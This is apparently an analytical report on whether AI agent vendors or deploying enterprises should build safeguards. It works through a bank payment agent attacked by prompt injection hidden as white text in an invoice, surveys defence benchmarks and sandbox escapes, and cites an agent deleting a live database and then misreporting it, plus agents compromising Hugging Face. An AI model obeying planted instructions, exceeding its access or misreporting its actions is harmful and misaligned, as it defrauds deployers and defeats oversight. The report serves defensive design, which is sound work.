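# Who should build the controls on autonomous AI agents: vendors or the enterprises that deploy them

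## The parties, the controls and the question

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools such as email, code or payment systems. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent keeps working until it finishes the task or gets stuck. To do this, it needs logins and permissions like those companies give to staff. Companies now connect agents to their email, customer records and payments. It is unsettled whether the firm that sells an agent, the company that uses it, or both should build the limits that keep it within its task.

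A bank might use an agent to pay its own suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent opens the attachment, finds the matching purchase order, compares the amounts and sends an instruction to the bank's payment system. Usually nobody at the bank looks at the invoice.

Several parties are involved in that payment. A model developer trained the language model that reads the invoice. An agent platform supplied the software that tracks the task, calls the tools and returns the results to the model. A cloud host runs the machines. The bank chose the product, gave it a mailbox and a login to the payment system, and wrote its instructions. An employee in the finance team handles the cases that the agent escalates, and a supplier is waiting to be paid.

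These roles often merge, since a model developer may sell a finished agent and a cloud company may sell everything down to the servers. "Vendor" therefore means any company that supplies an agent or the model inside it. "Enterprise" means the organisation that puts the agent to work in its own systems, in this case the bank. (Laws usually call it the deployer.)

The supplier and the bank's account holders have contracts with the bank but not with the vendor. The agent might reach the account holders' money if someone connects it to the wrong ledger. Outsiders have no contract with either company. They include a person whose home address is in an invoice that the agent forwards to a stranger, and a firm whose servers the agent breaks into. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as the law firm Dickinson Wright notes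 in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

Any of the parties can be at fault for such harm. A National Law Review commentary for companies that buy AI tools lists the model, the application, the hosting and the customer's own set-up as possible sources of the risk.

### Telling the agent and stopping the agent

Suppose the bank wants a person to approve every payment above £10,000 before it goes out. It can write that rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. Or it can set the payment system to reject any request above £10,000 made under the agent's login without an approval attached.

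The written rule works only if the model follows it. It is a model-level safeguard. These safeguards, chiefly training and filtering, make a model less likely to attempt a harmful action but don't make the action impossible. The payment system that refuses is an architectural control, meaning a limit that the system around the model enforces regardless of what the model does.

The gap between the two is wider than it looks because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and for the material it works on. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes without a surname, explains the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model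 to approve it. A fraudster can do the same to the bank by adding a line of white text to an invoice, claiming that the limit does not apply to this supplier. This attack is called prompt injection, and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. He advises designers to put more effort into "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", meaning ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same request.

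*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program it runs. The paper's design places a checkpoint between the model and everything it can affect. The checkpoint, called a tool gateway when it controls an agent's tools, compares each requested action with a written policy and then permits or rejects it. The design works only if every action that matters passes through the checkpoint and the agent cannot alter the checkpoint or the policy. The checkpoint rejects a forbidden action whether the model requests it because of a hidden instruction, a mistake or an aim of its own.

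But the checkpoint enforces only the rules somebody wrote down. If the bank owes a supplier £108,000, its agent can send twelve payments of £9,000 and each one passes. If a fraudster changes the account number on a genuine £4,000 invoice, the limit won't stop the payment. For that case, ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* suggests a separate process, outside the agent's control, that verifies any change to a supplier's bank details. The researchers concede that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people meant, and they call verifying this an open problem.

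*Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), by analysts at SiliconANGLE, describes an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email, and that sends the records to the wrong person without exceeding its permissions. Model-level safeguards are still needed because they are sometimes the only barrier to a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid.

### Four questions inside one word

People who argue about "responsibility" for agents are usually arguing about several questions, which may have different answers: who can build a control, who should pay for it, who must prove that it works, and who compensates the people harmed when it fails.

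*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a scenario that is a good test case because it closely resembles the bank's. To reduce friction, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, and then modifies contracts and approves payments. These actions appear in the logs as the work of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

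The organisation could have supplied the missing control by granting less access. The agent platform's vendor could have supplied it by shipping the product with access to nothing, so that the organisation had to add each system deliberately. If the product offered only all-or-nothing access to the mailbox, the organisation could not have narrowed that access inside the product.

The party that builds a control may well not be the one that pays for it. A platform can build a fine-grained permission system once and spread the cost over all its customers, while a bank that builds its own gateway bears the whole cost. Either can pass on some of the cost, the platform through its prices and the bank by bargaining for a discount or for the feature itself.

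Proof of what an agent did gets less attention than it deserves. In the scenario, the logs are misleading because they make the theft look like routine business. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what records would have to show for a regulator or court to rely on them: who controlled each part of a workflow, what evidence was available, and when somebody could have intervened. It also raises the question of who re-tests an agent after an update or a new tool, since a test result describes only the agent as it was when tested.

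An October 2026 article in the Observer uses a precedent from banking to argue that no agent should be able to alter the only authoritative record of what it did. Nick Leeson ran the Singapore trading operation of Barings, a British bank, and also controlled the back office that recorded and settled his trades. He concealed losses of about £827 million, and the bank collapsed in 1995. The same worry plausibly applies to a vendor that alone tests its own containment, or to an enterprise that alone audits the permissions it granted.

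Contracts and law determine who must compensate the supplier whose money went to a criminal, and they can do so regardless of who could have prevented the loss. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A bill now in the US Senate would expose both the builders and the operators of agents to liability.

SiliconANGLE's analysts similarly distinguish between operating a control, being accountable for the outcome and bearing the cost. They say a vendor may operate the control while the customer remains accountable for the outcome, and the contract may assign the cost to someone else.

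### Three positions

Some hold that vendors should ship agents with protective settings already on and with architectural controls that confine them to a defined set of systems, data and network connections. Among public bodies, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come closest to this view. In a part of their guidance addressed mainly to developers and vendors, they recommend building in "fail-safe defaults and containment mechanisms", though they also give the operators of agents a long list of duties. The usual argument for this view is vendors' expertise. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes developers for leaving security to ambiguous prompts or to end users who cannot fully assess the risks, and advocates hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple call.

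Others hold the enterprise responsible for the agents it connects to its systems. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, told ITPro that an organisation deploying an agent must be accountable for its use and cannot blame the supplier after letting the agent in. The Observer article says that when a bank's agent moves money without authority, the bank answers to its clients and regulators.

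A third group holds vendors responsible for some controls and enterprises for others. In TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026), Bernard Montel, a technology officer at the security vendor Tenable, says the developer is responsible for baseline safety, instruction-following and model-level guardrails. He says the business is "entirely responsible" for the permissions, system access and environment it gives the agent.

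Separating the four questions resolves some of this disagreement. The claim that agents should ship contained is about who builds the controls. Caviston's claim is mostly about who answers for the result, and he allows that a provider may share responsibility for a defect. The Observer author wants deployers to take the lead but also expects cloud providers and agent platforms to build controls into the infrastructure they run. One can accept all of these positions together. The remaining dispute is narrower and harder. It concerns what an agent should be able to do before the customer changes any settings, and who bears the loss if the customer never changes them.

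Montel's split is also problematic because it gives the vendor the model-level safeguards, which cannot make any action impossible, and the enterprise nearly all of the architectural controls. He adds that liability shifts back to a vendor if it promises specific, deterministic limits that then fail because of a defect, but a vendor can avoid that liability by not promising such limits.

Montel also infers who is liable for the damage directly from who set the permissions. That inference is sound if the enterprise ignored a narrower setting, but much weaker if the product didn't offer one. But he also says in the interview that strict liability and insurers' conditions would push developers to build in execution limits from the start, which would require more of vendors than his division of responsibility does.

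The three companies with an officer or a product in this debate all have something to sell. Tenable sells security products. The consultancy Cognizant, which argues in *Systems of trust* (2026) that only containment gives an enterprise controls it owns and can show evidence of, sells services to enterprises. Archive360 supplies software, and suppliers have an interest in customers accepting the blame. These interests are a reason to check the companies' arguments against the technical facts, but they do not refute those arguments.

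### Why the timing matters

Customers build workflows around the default permissions they receive. Suppose the platform lets the bank's agent act with the full rights of the employee who set it up. After a year, the bank has forty workflows that rely on those rights, other agents use this agent's output, and the finance team no longer does the work by hand. If the platform then narrows the default, it will break workflows at the bank and at thousands of other customers in the same week. The platform will probably add a switch that restores the old behaviour, and most customers will probably use it.

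David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the general problem: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow (reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology gather around it and obstruct political control. With agents, these groups would include the vendor that earns money on each task and the bank that has already cut its accounts team.

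David C fears that prompt injection will cause a wave of compromises like the one SQL injection caused, this time without a complete technical fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. By his account, people first described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites used SQL databases and few had mitigated the risk. Defaults improved after a decade of compromises and data leaks.

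The opposing view is that nobody can write the right controls in advance and firms have to learn them from use. The SQL history offers some support for this view, since breaches led to the better defaults. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept that unpredictable behaviour makes the risks hard to assess fully before deployment. ITPro similarly points out that a successful demonstration only shows what happens under test conditions.

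*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a structural reason. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. A user gives an agent its task in everyday language, and the permissions the agent should have change with the task. The bank also will not know how large a price discrepancy the agent should allow until it has seen many invoices.

This argument is convincing for settings, such as the size of a spending limit, but weak for the mechanisms themselves. It is clear before any live payments that a payment agent should have a spending limit, a log it cannot edit and an off switch. Companies can learn from use whether the limit should be £10,000 or £2,000, and changing the number takes a minute. Adding a limit to a product that never had one takes much more work, and that can be done before the agent goes live.

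The six agencies' advice on timing fits this reading. They recommend phased deployment, in which the operator widens an agent's access and autonomy step by step and withdraws them after failures. A product without adjustable permissions cannot support that. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would presumably rule out an agent that can move money. The bank could start with an agent that matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts payments for a person to release, and count how often the drafts are wrong before letting the agent release payments itself.

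## Which controls a vendor can build and which only the enterprise can

Suppose the bank has checked its agent's drafts for a few months, found few mistakes, and now lets the agent release payments of up to £10,000 by itself. A regular supplier emails an invoice for £8,400. The purchase order is genuine and the amount matches. But a fraudster has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added a paragraph of white text to the attachment. According to the text, the supplier has moved to a new bank account, and the agent should update the supplier's record, pay the new account and upload the bank's full supplier list to a web address.

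The fraudster wants to change a record, get a payment and steal a file. Different controls stop each of these, and some require access or knowledge that only one of the companies involved has.

### Why the model cannot be the last barrier

The model may ignore the white text. Model developers train for this, and agent platforms add filters that search incoming text for planted instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well such safeguards hold up against an attacker who adapts. It cites Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks around each of twelve published defences. Most of the defences had almost no successful attacks on record, but the new attacks beat most of them over 90% of the time. The paper also cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which the company has since replaced.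 In coding tasks, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The rates may differ for invoices, and newer models may do better, but a fraudster can send a hundred invoices for almost no money.

SQL injection had a structural cure. A modern database fixes the shape of a command before it looks at what the user typed, so the typed text cannot become part of the command. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this works because SQL has a grammar, which everyday language lacks. They conclude that the separation has to happen outside the model. (Their employer, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on that principle.)

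Only the model developer can retrain a closed model, so training it to resist attacks is largely the developer's job. This training reduces the number of attacks that reach the other controls, and it is sometimes the only defence when the agent's text is itself harmful, such as a misleading summary that an employee acts on.

### Where the agent runs and what it can contact

From here on, this report assumes that the model falls for the trick. The agent has opened the attachment in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container for reading files and running code. The sandbox keeps whatever runs inside it away from the host computer and other customers' data. It would have confined a virus in the attachment, but it doesn't stop the payment, because the agent requests that through a connection the bank opened on purpose. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) similarly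 leaves out sandboxing because it concentrates on attacks that no sandbox can stop.

Sandboxes commonly fail where the agent interacts with trusted software outside them. Ziv Karliner, who heads the agent-security vendor Pillar Security, writes in a commentary for SC Media that his research team presented seven cases in which agents in popular coding tools escaped their sandboxes this way. He concludes that the boundary must include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. At the bank, that might include a reporting program that automatically imports the agent's spreadsheets. The company that runs the machines has to build the sandbox. For a hosted product, that is the vendor or its cloud host, but the vendor has no way of knowing about the bank's reporting program.

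Network limits restrict which addresses the agent's machine can contact. Here they stop the upload of the supplier list because the fraudster's web address is not permitted. They would not stop the agent from emailing the list, since the bank's mail server has to be permitted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the model developers' industry body, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The payment agent has all three. One remedy in the brief is to allow outgoing email only to approved recipients.

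If a bank's agent runs on the vendor's servers, only the vendor can enforce limits on the traffic leaving them. Only the agent's requests to the bank's own systems pass through the bank's firewall. The bank has to provide the list of legitimate destinations, because it knows its suppliers.

### The agent's own login

The agent now tries to change the account number in the supplier's record. Its success depends on whose login it uses and what that login permits.

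Banks have long separated duties, so that an employee who edits suppliers' bank details cannot also release payments to them. A payment system can apply that rule to an agent only if it can distinguish the agent from everybody else. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) sets out the requirements: one persistent identity for each running agent, a registered purpose, controlled custody of its keys, and checks on the separation of duties. Short-lived credentials also limit how long a stolen login works.

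This control most often fails when an agent uses a person's login. If the agent acts as the finance manager, the system treats it as a manager who is allowed to do both jobs. The control also fails when one agent hands work to another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that ordinary access control checks a request against the rights of whoever makes it, and cannot evaluate the chain of delegation that gave an agent its authority. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes re-checking permissions at every handoff. The bank issues and revokes identities in its own systems, but the product has to accept a separate identity for each agent, and some products may only be able to store an employee's password.

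Least privilege then determines what the identity can do. The agent needs to read supplier records and purchase orders and to request payments. It doesn't need to edit a supplier's bank details, so if the bank withholds that permission, the fraudster's first demand fails. In Karliner's nearly identical example, an agent that reconciles invoices may propose corrections but should need separate authorisation to change a vendor's bank details or make a payment, even if it concludes that doing so would resolve a discrepancy.

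*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) observes that a policy permissive enough for every task is too broad to block attacks, while a policy written for one task is too narrow for others. This is a serious problem for a general office assistant but should be milder for a payment agent, which does much the same job all day.

### The check on the payment

The record is unchanged, but the model still acts on the hidden paragraph and requests a payment of £8,400 to the new account. The amount is within the limit, so a tool gateway that checks only the amount allows the payment.

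Xiang and colleagues give an example of a better rule, which allows a transfer only to a verified contact. For the bank, a sensible version would permit a payment only if all of the following hold:

- the account number matches the one in the supplier's record
- the supplier has an open purchase order, and this payment plus earlier ones does not exceed its total
- the agent's payments to this supplier today come to less than £10,000

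The first condition stops the fraud. The other two deal with the agent that splits £108,000 into twelve payments of £9,000, because they examine the sequence of requests as well as each request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* treats harmful sequences of individually allowed steps as a basic weakness of access control.

The gateway also needs rules for its own failures. If it cannot reach the supplier records, it should refuse the payment, which engineers call failing closed. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* recommends this wherever a system cannot verify an agent's mandate. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* adds that an agent must not get around a refusal by trying another tool or another agent. A gateway would fail on this point if it covered the payment system but not the accounting package's own "pay now" function. It would also fail if its supplier record were already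 wrong because somebody had believed a fraudulent phone call.

Either a competent software company or a large bank can build the checkpoint. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) places the component that holds the rules inside the enterprise's trust boundary, isolated from the agents, and puts small enforcement programs beside each agent to intercept its requests. This gives the bank control but adds overhead. In a worked example in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026), which separates planning, data access and action in a similar way, answering a single question takes 27 exchanges between components. Wherever the checkpoint sits, the rule depends on the supplier file and the purchase orders, and a vendor selling to thousands of customers does not know which account belongs to this supplier.

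### A person's approval

Suppliers sometimes change banks, so a gateway that always refused a new account would eventually leave a genuine supplier unpaid. Refused payments should therefore go to a person, who rings the supplier on the number already on file. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, the gateway returns one of three results (authorised, needs approval, denied). When an action needs approval, the system stops the agent and saves its state.

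The vendor has to build the ability to pause an agent mid-task, because without it the agent cannot wait for a person's approval. A bank that deploys the agent has to decide which payments need approval and employ people with the time and authority to refuse them.

Approval fails in two common ways. People who see hundreds of requests start approving them without checking, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this can create an illusion of oversight. The approver may also be relying on a summary the agent wrote, and an agent misled by the hidden paragraph could write "supplier has confirmed new bank details". Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on actions don't stop an injection whose effect is misleading text. So the approval screen should take the old and new account numbers directly from the bank's records and the payment request, and show that they differ.

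### Records and the off switch

If every earlier control fails, the payment goes through. Logs cannot recover the money, but they determine how soon the bank finds out and whether anyone can work out why it happened. The payment system's log shows £8,400 going to an account under a valid login, which looks normal. Only the log of what the agent read contains the white text, so an investigator needs both. The bank holds the payment log, and for a hosted product the vendor holds the agent's log.

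A useful log records what the agent attempted, what the controls allowed and what they blocked, as Karliner recommends. A string of refused edits to supplier records would be an early warning of the invoice fraud. The log should be out of the agent's reach and should not rely on the agent's own reports. The consultancy Bain advises checking outcomes against the systems the agent touched. It cites a coding agent that deleted a live database and then wrongly told the developer that the deletion was irreversible.

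Stopping an agent takes several steps, and no single company controls all of them. The operator of the servers can halt the program. The bank can revoke the agent's login and freeze its queued payments, and it needs no help if it issued the login itself. A model developer can cut off access to the model, which would stop this agent and possibly many others. Bain regards an untested stop as no control at all, and a kill switch as useless without signals that show when to use it. A test should interrupt the agent mid-task, because an agent stopped after marking an invoice as paid but before paying it leaves an incorrect record that someone has to fix.

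### Keeping instructions apart from data

The gateway catches a bad request after the model has made it. Other designs are meant to keep the hidden paragraph from influencing the request. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the basic version, which uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values but cannot call any tools.

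In the invoice example, the planning model receives only the bank's instruction to pay invoices that match an order. It fetches the attachment without seeing the contents, which the system stores under a label such as "document 1". The quarantined model reads document 1 and fills in a form with fields for supplier, order number, amount and account. The planning model then passes the form to the payment tool. The white text cannot add a step to the plan, so the agent never tries to upload the supplier list.

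An instruction planted in an invoice can still corrupt the account field. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly warns that if an agent emails calendar entries to someone's boss, a planted instruction cannot make the agent do anything new but can rewrite the email. The bank would have to take the account number from its own supplier record and never from the invoice. Even with the separation, the bank still has to determine which of its data to trust.

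*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. The same rule applies to the planning model's context, so once the planner reads an untrusted document, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted. The policy for a consequential tool, such as a payment, permits a call only if the planner decided on it while its context was still trusted. A planner that reads an untrusted invoice to decide what to do next can therefore no longer make payments.

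FIDES was tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of 97 simulated office tasks with planted injections. The unprotected agent carried out 152 of the injected instructions, while FIDES with its policies on carried out none. But even without an attack, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5% with the policies on. Many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

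Most of that loss comes from GPT-4o's difficulty in working with text it cannot see. With the two-model design in place but the policies off, FIDES completed 65.0% of the banking tasks, so about 34 of the 46 points were lost without them. A stronger reasoning model, o1, came within 6.3% of the unprotected agent across all tasks, again with the policies off. This part of the loss should shrink as models improve, but the part that comes from refusing to act on untrusted text will remain.

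Progent (Shi et al.) puts a gateway in front of an agent's tools without changing the agent. A language model writes a list of permitted calls from the user's request and revises it as the work goes on. A separate program, based on logic rather than a language model, checks whether each revision narrows or widens the list. Narrowing takes effect at once, but widening needs approval, as only 6% of revisions did in tests. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in task completion, even though every widening was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the widening revisions instead, no attack succeeded.

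Narisetty and colleagues later got less favorable results when they ran Progent with a small open-weight model. It gave a good deal of protection, but the agent completed fewer tasks and made about 15 times as many model calls per task. The attack they designed against Progent did no better than the standard one, though they concede that it may have been weak.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that a defence can score well on the AgentDojo benchmark by sticking to its first plan, because only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and that include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before checkout. CaMeL, a two-model design that fixes its plan at the start, completed none of them.

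| Design | Reported by | Test | Successful attacks, without and with it | Tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* | AgentDojo banking, GPT-4o | 48 injections; 0 | 98.8%; 52.5% (no attack) |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9%; 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues | Part of AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8%; 4.2% | 45.2%; 27.1% |
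| Progent | Li and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8%; 1.7% | 55.5%; 5.8% |
| DRIFT (plan with later revisions) | Li and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8%; 0.8% | 55.5%; 27.1% |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8%; 0% | 55.5%; 0% |

The AgentDyn results need some care because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, so nobody could approve or refuse an action. They also deliberately chose somewhat older models, because newer ones have probably trained on the standard attack. Meta SecAlign, a model-level safeguard, gave the best balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks. Agents using it completed 53.4% of tasks under attack and obeyed the planted instructions in 9.0% of attacks. That attack success rate may be tolerable for a shopping assistant, but it is too high for an agent that releases payments.

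The bank would probably do better than these averages, because paying invoices is repetitive and somebody can write the policy in advance. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports no successful attacks on AgentDojo, even from an attacker who adapts, but the testers had supplied the correct policy for each task. In the Narisetty test, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on the banking tasks from 19.0% to 1.9%, while the share of tasks completed stayed at 31.9%. This result is tentative evidence because the test used only eight tasks and a weak model.

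Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair to the strict designs. An unprotected agent completes more tasks in the benchmark, but in practice its owner makes it ask permission for almost every consequential step. They therefore count the approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. With labels, an agent has to ask only about actions it cannot show to be within the policy, which cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. A planner that knows the policies and plans around them cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

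Part of that gain comes from letting a person vouch for a whole document once instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email with ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. This would be dangerous with the invoice, because an employee who opened it would see a clean page and unknowingly vouch for the white text too. The counting method also assumes that people approve correctly.

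### What each side needs from the other

The bank could have stopped the £8,400 payment with one rule comparing two account numbers, provided that it had a checkpoint where it could put the rule. TechTarget's *AI agents in enterprise software* recommends that buyers ask vendors for ceilings on an agent's privileges, adjustable approval thresholds, a fixed list of permitted tools, and tamper-evident logs. If the product has none of these, the bank can write policies but can't enforce them inside the product.

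The vendor depends on the bank in turn. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) goes through a series of enterprise scenarios and argues that in each one, whether an action is acceptable depends on local facts, so the provider is poorly placed to judge. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once somebody connects the model to particular tools.

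Both arguments are about the rules. A vendor can build a field for the bank to enter genuine accounts without knowing which accounts are genuine. *Regulating AI Agents* itself warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which works badly when users lack practical control.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective, and warns that careful training may not be enough to secure a deployment that gives the model broad permissions. The table shows what each party can contribute. "Platform" means the company that supplies and runs the agent's software. That company may also be the model developer.

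| Control | Model developer | Platform | Enterprise | Effect on the false invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level safeguards | Trains the model | Adds filters | Can add filters, cannot retrain a closed model | May ignore the white text, with no guarantee |
| Isolated execution | Little | Builds it | Builds it only if it hosts the agent; knows what uses the output | None on the payment |
| Network limits | Little | Enforces them on its servers | Supplies the list; enforces it on its own network | Stop the upload |
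| Identity and short-lived credentials | Little | Accepts one identity per agent | Issues and revokes them | Make separation of duties possible |
| Least privilege | Little | Offers narrow permissions | Chooses them; enforces them in its own systems | Stops the change to the record |
| Tool gateway | Little | Builds it, including for built-in tools | Writes the rules; can guard its own systems | Stops the payment |
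| Human approval | Little | Pauses the task and saves its state | Sets thresholds, provides staff | Stops the payment if the approver sees both account numbers |
| Logs | Records calls to the model | Records what the agent read and requested | Records what its systems did | Reveal the fraud afterwards |
| Means of stopping | Withdraws the model | Halts the agent | Revokes logins, freezes payments | Limits further losses |

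The bank can enforce several of the controls in the enterprise column "in its own systems", without the vendor's cooperation. If the bank runs the payment system, it can reject unverified accounts there, however badly the agent product is designed. The bank loses this fallback when the agent's vendor also runs the system that executes the action.

### How the split moves with the form of purchase

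Enterprises buy agents in roughly three forms. The most complete is the finished product, such as an agent built into an accounting package. The vendor writes the instructions, chooses the model, runs the program and supplies the tools, and the customer gets a settings page. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, provides some evidence that outsiders can add little to such a product. It has two versions. One is a proxy that a customer can place between a finished agent and its external tools without changing the agent's code. The proxy cannot protect the product's built-in tools, because calls to them never pass through it. The other version is a library that also covers built-in tools. It takes only a few lines of code, but normally only the agent's developer can add them. If the accounting package also holds the supplier records and sends the payments, the customer may have no checkpoint of its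 own before the money leaves. The vendor then has to build nearly all of the control mechanisms, and the customer can only choose settings, handle approvals and decide whether to buy the product.

A configurable platform is the middle case. The customer assembles the agent from the platform's parts, connects its own systems and writes the instructions. According to Bain, the major platforms are building in identity, a registry of agents, a gateway, testing and monitoring, so most organisations now choose whose controls to adopt and where to add their own. The table fits this form best, since the platform supplies the mechanisms and the bank supplies the rules. It is also the form in which each side can most easily hold the other responsible. The vendor can blame a setting that the bank never changed, and the bank can reply that nobody told it the setting mattered.

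The third form is the bare model behind a programming interface. The bank sends text to the model developer and receives text back, some of which is a request for a tool call. The bank's own program controls whether that call is carried out. The bank can now have every architectural control in the table, but none exists until the bank or a contractor builds it. The developer has no access to the payment system and can do little about the false invoice beyond training the model to ignore the white text. Its remaining duties are to be honest about how often that training fails and to give notice before it changes the model. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* points out that the text sent to a hosted model is itself a way for data to leave, so the bank also has to consider what it sends.

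An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the bank builds its own agent around such a model and runs it on its own machines, no vendor monitors for attacks, can withdraw a faulty version or owes the bank a fix. The bank does gain full access, so it can place a checkpoint anywhere, record everything the model reads and, if it has the skill, retrain the model. It can also use other people's work, since Meta SecAlign is a retrained version of the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and Progent's code is public. But someone at the bank has to find these parts, connect them, test them together and repeat the tests after every change.

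The Narisetty experiment illustrates this fairly well on a small scale, using a downloaded model, a downloaded gateway and one rented or purchased processor. The system resisted 95.8% of standard attacks and completed about a quarter of the tasks. The researchers did not try an attack optimised with access to the model's internals, which open weights make easier. A large bank could run that test itself before giving the agent access to any money. A firm with three IT staff probably could not, and buying a product with built-in controls may be its only realistic way to have them.

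## How published frameworks divide the work

Several organisations have tried to set out who does what for AI agents, mostly by borrowing the shared responsibility model from cloud computing. This model is a published list of the security tasks a supplier performs and the ones it leaves to the customer. In Amazon's version, Amazon secures the buildings, the machines and the software that runs them, while the customer secures whatever it puts there, including its data, user accounts and settings. The customer has the most to do when it rents bare machines and the least when it buys a finished application.

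The model made it clear to cautious firms what they were buying, which probably helped cloud services to spread. It also made customers responsible for their own wrong settings. Amazon's storage folders, called buckets, were private by default, but many customers opened them to the internet by mistake. In 2018 Amazon added a switch that blocks public access, and since April 2023 it has turned the switch on for every new bucket. Customers still bore most of the cost of mistakes. In 2019 a former Amazon employee got through a badly configured firewall and stole data on about 106 million people from Capital One's cloud storage. A US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million but did not fine Amazon.

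### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake is a US company that stores and analyses other companies' data. In spring 2024, criminals logged in to its customers' accounts and copied their data. Mandiant, a security firm which investigated the thefts, notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. The victims included Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and AT&T. The data taken from AT&T included call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers.

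The criminals used passwords that malware had collected, in some cases years earlier, from the computers of customers' staff and contractors. The accounts they entered lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Snowflake offered the feature but left it to each user to turn on.

In a joint statement with Mandiant and another security firm, CrowdStrike, Snowflake said at first that it had found no evidence of a flaw, misconfiguration or breach in its own platform. It said the attackers had gone after users who logged in with only a password. Nobody has shown that to be wrong, and under the shared responsibility model logins were the customer's job. (Snowflake also disclosed that someone had entered a former employee's demo account, which lacked a second factor too.)

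But Snowflake gave customers' administrators no built-in way to require multi-factor authentication for every user until July 2024, after the thefts. Before then, a company could require it only by routing staff through a separate login service. In October 2024 Snowflake turned multi-factor authentication on by default for users of new accounts. In December it announced that it would also phase out password-only logins for existing accounts, with a target of November 2025.

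Snowflake's product was probably part of the cause, because so many separate customers made the same mistake. It is also fair to ask why AT&T and Santander, which have large security departments, left such valuable data behind a password. The written division of work was clear throughout and settled who would be blamed, but it did not prevent the thefts. Snowflake's later change protected new customers without changing that division.

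Snowflake's new default covers human users, so it does little for agents. An agent has no phone to receive a code and logs in with a key or token. The equivalent default for an agent would be a credential that expires quickly and gives very little access.

### Secure by design

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had been arguing since April 2023 that suppliers should prevent this kind of failure. Under its secure-by-design doctrine, software makers should take responsibility for their customers' security and ship products with the important protections already on, at no extra charge. Instead of the usual "hardening guides", which tell customers what to turn on, CISA wanted suppliers to publish "loosening guides" that explain the risks of turning something off. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge that CISA had drafted, and Snowflake signed later.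 One of the pledge's goals was wider use of multi-factor authentication within a year.

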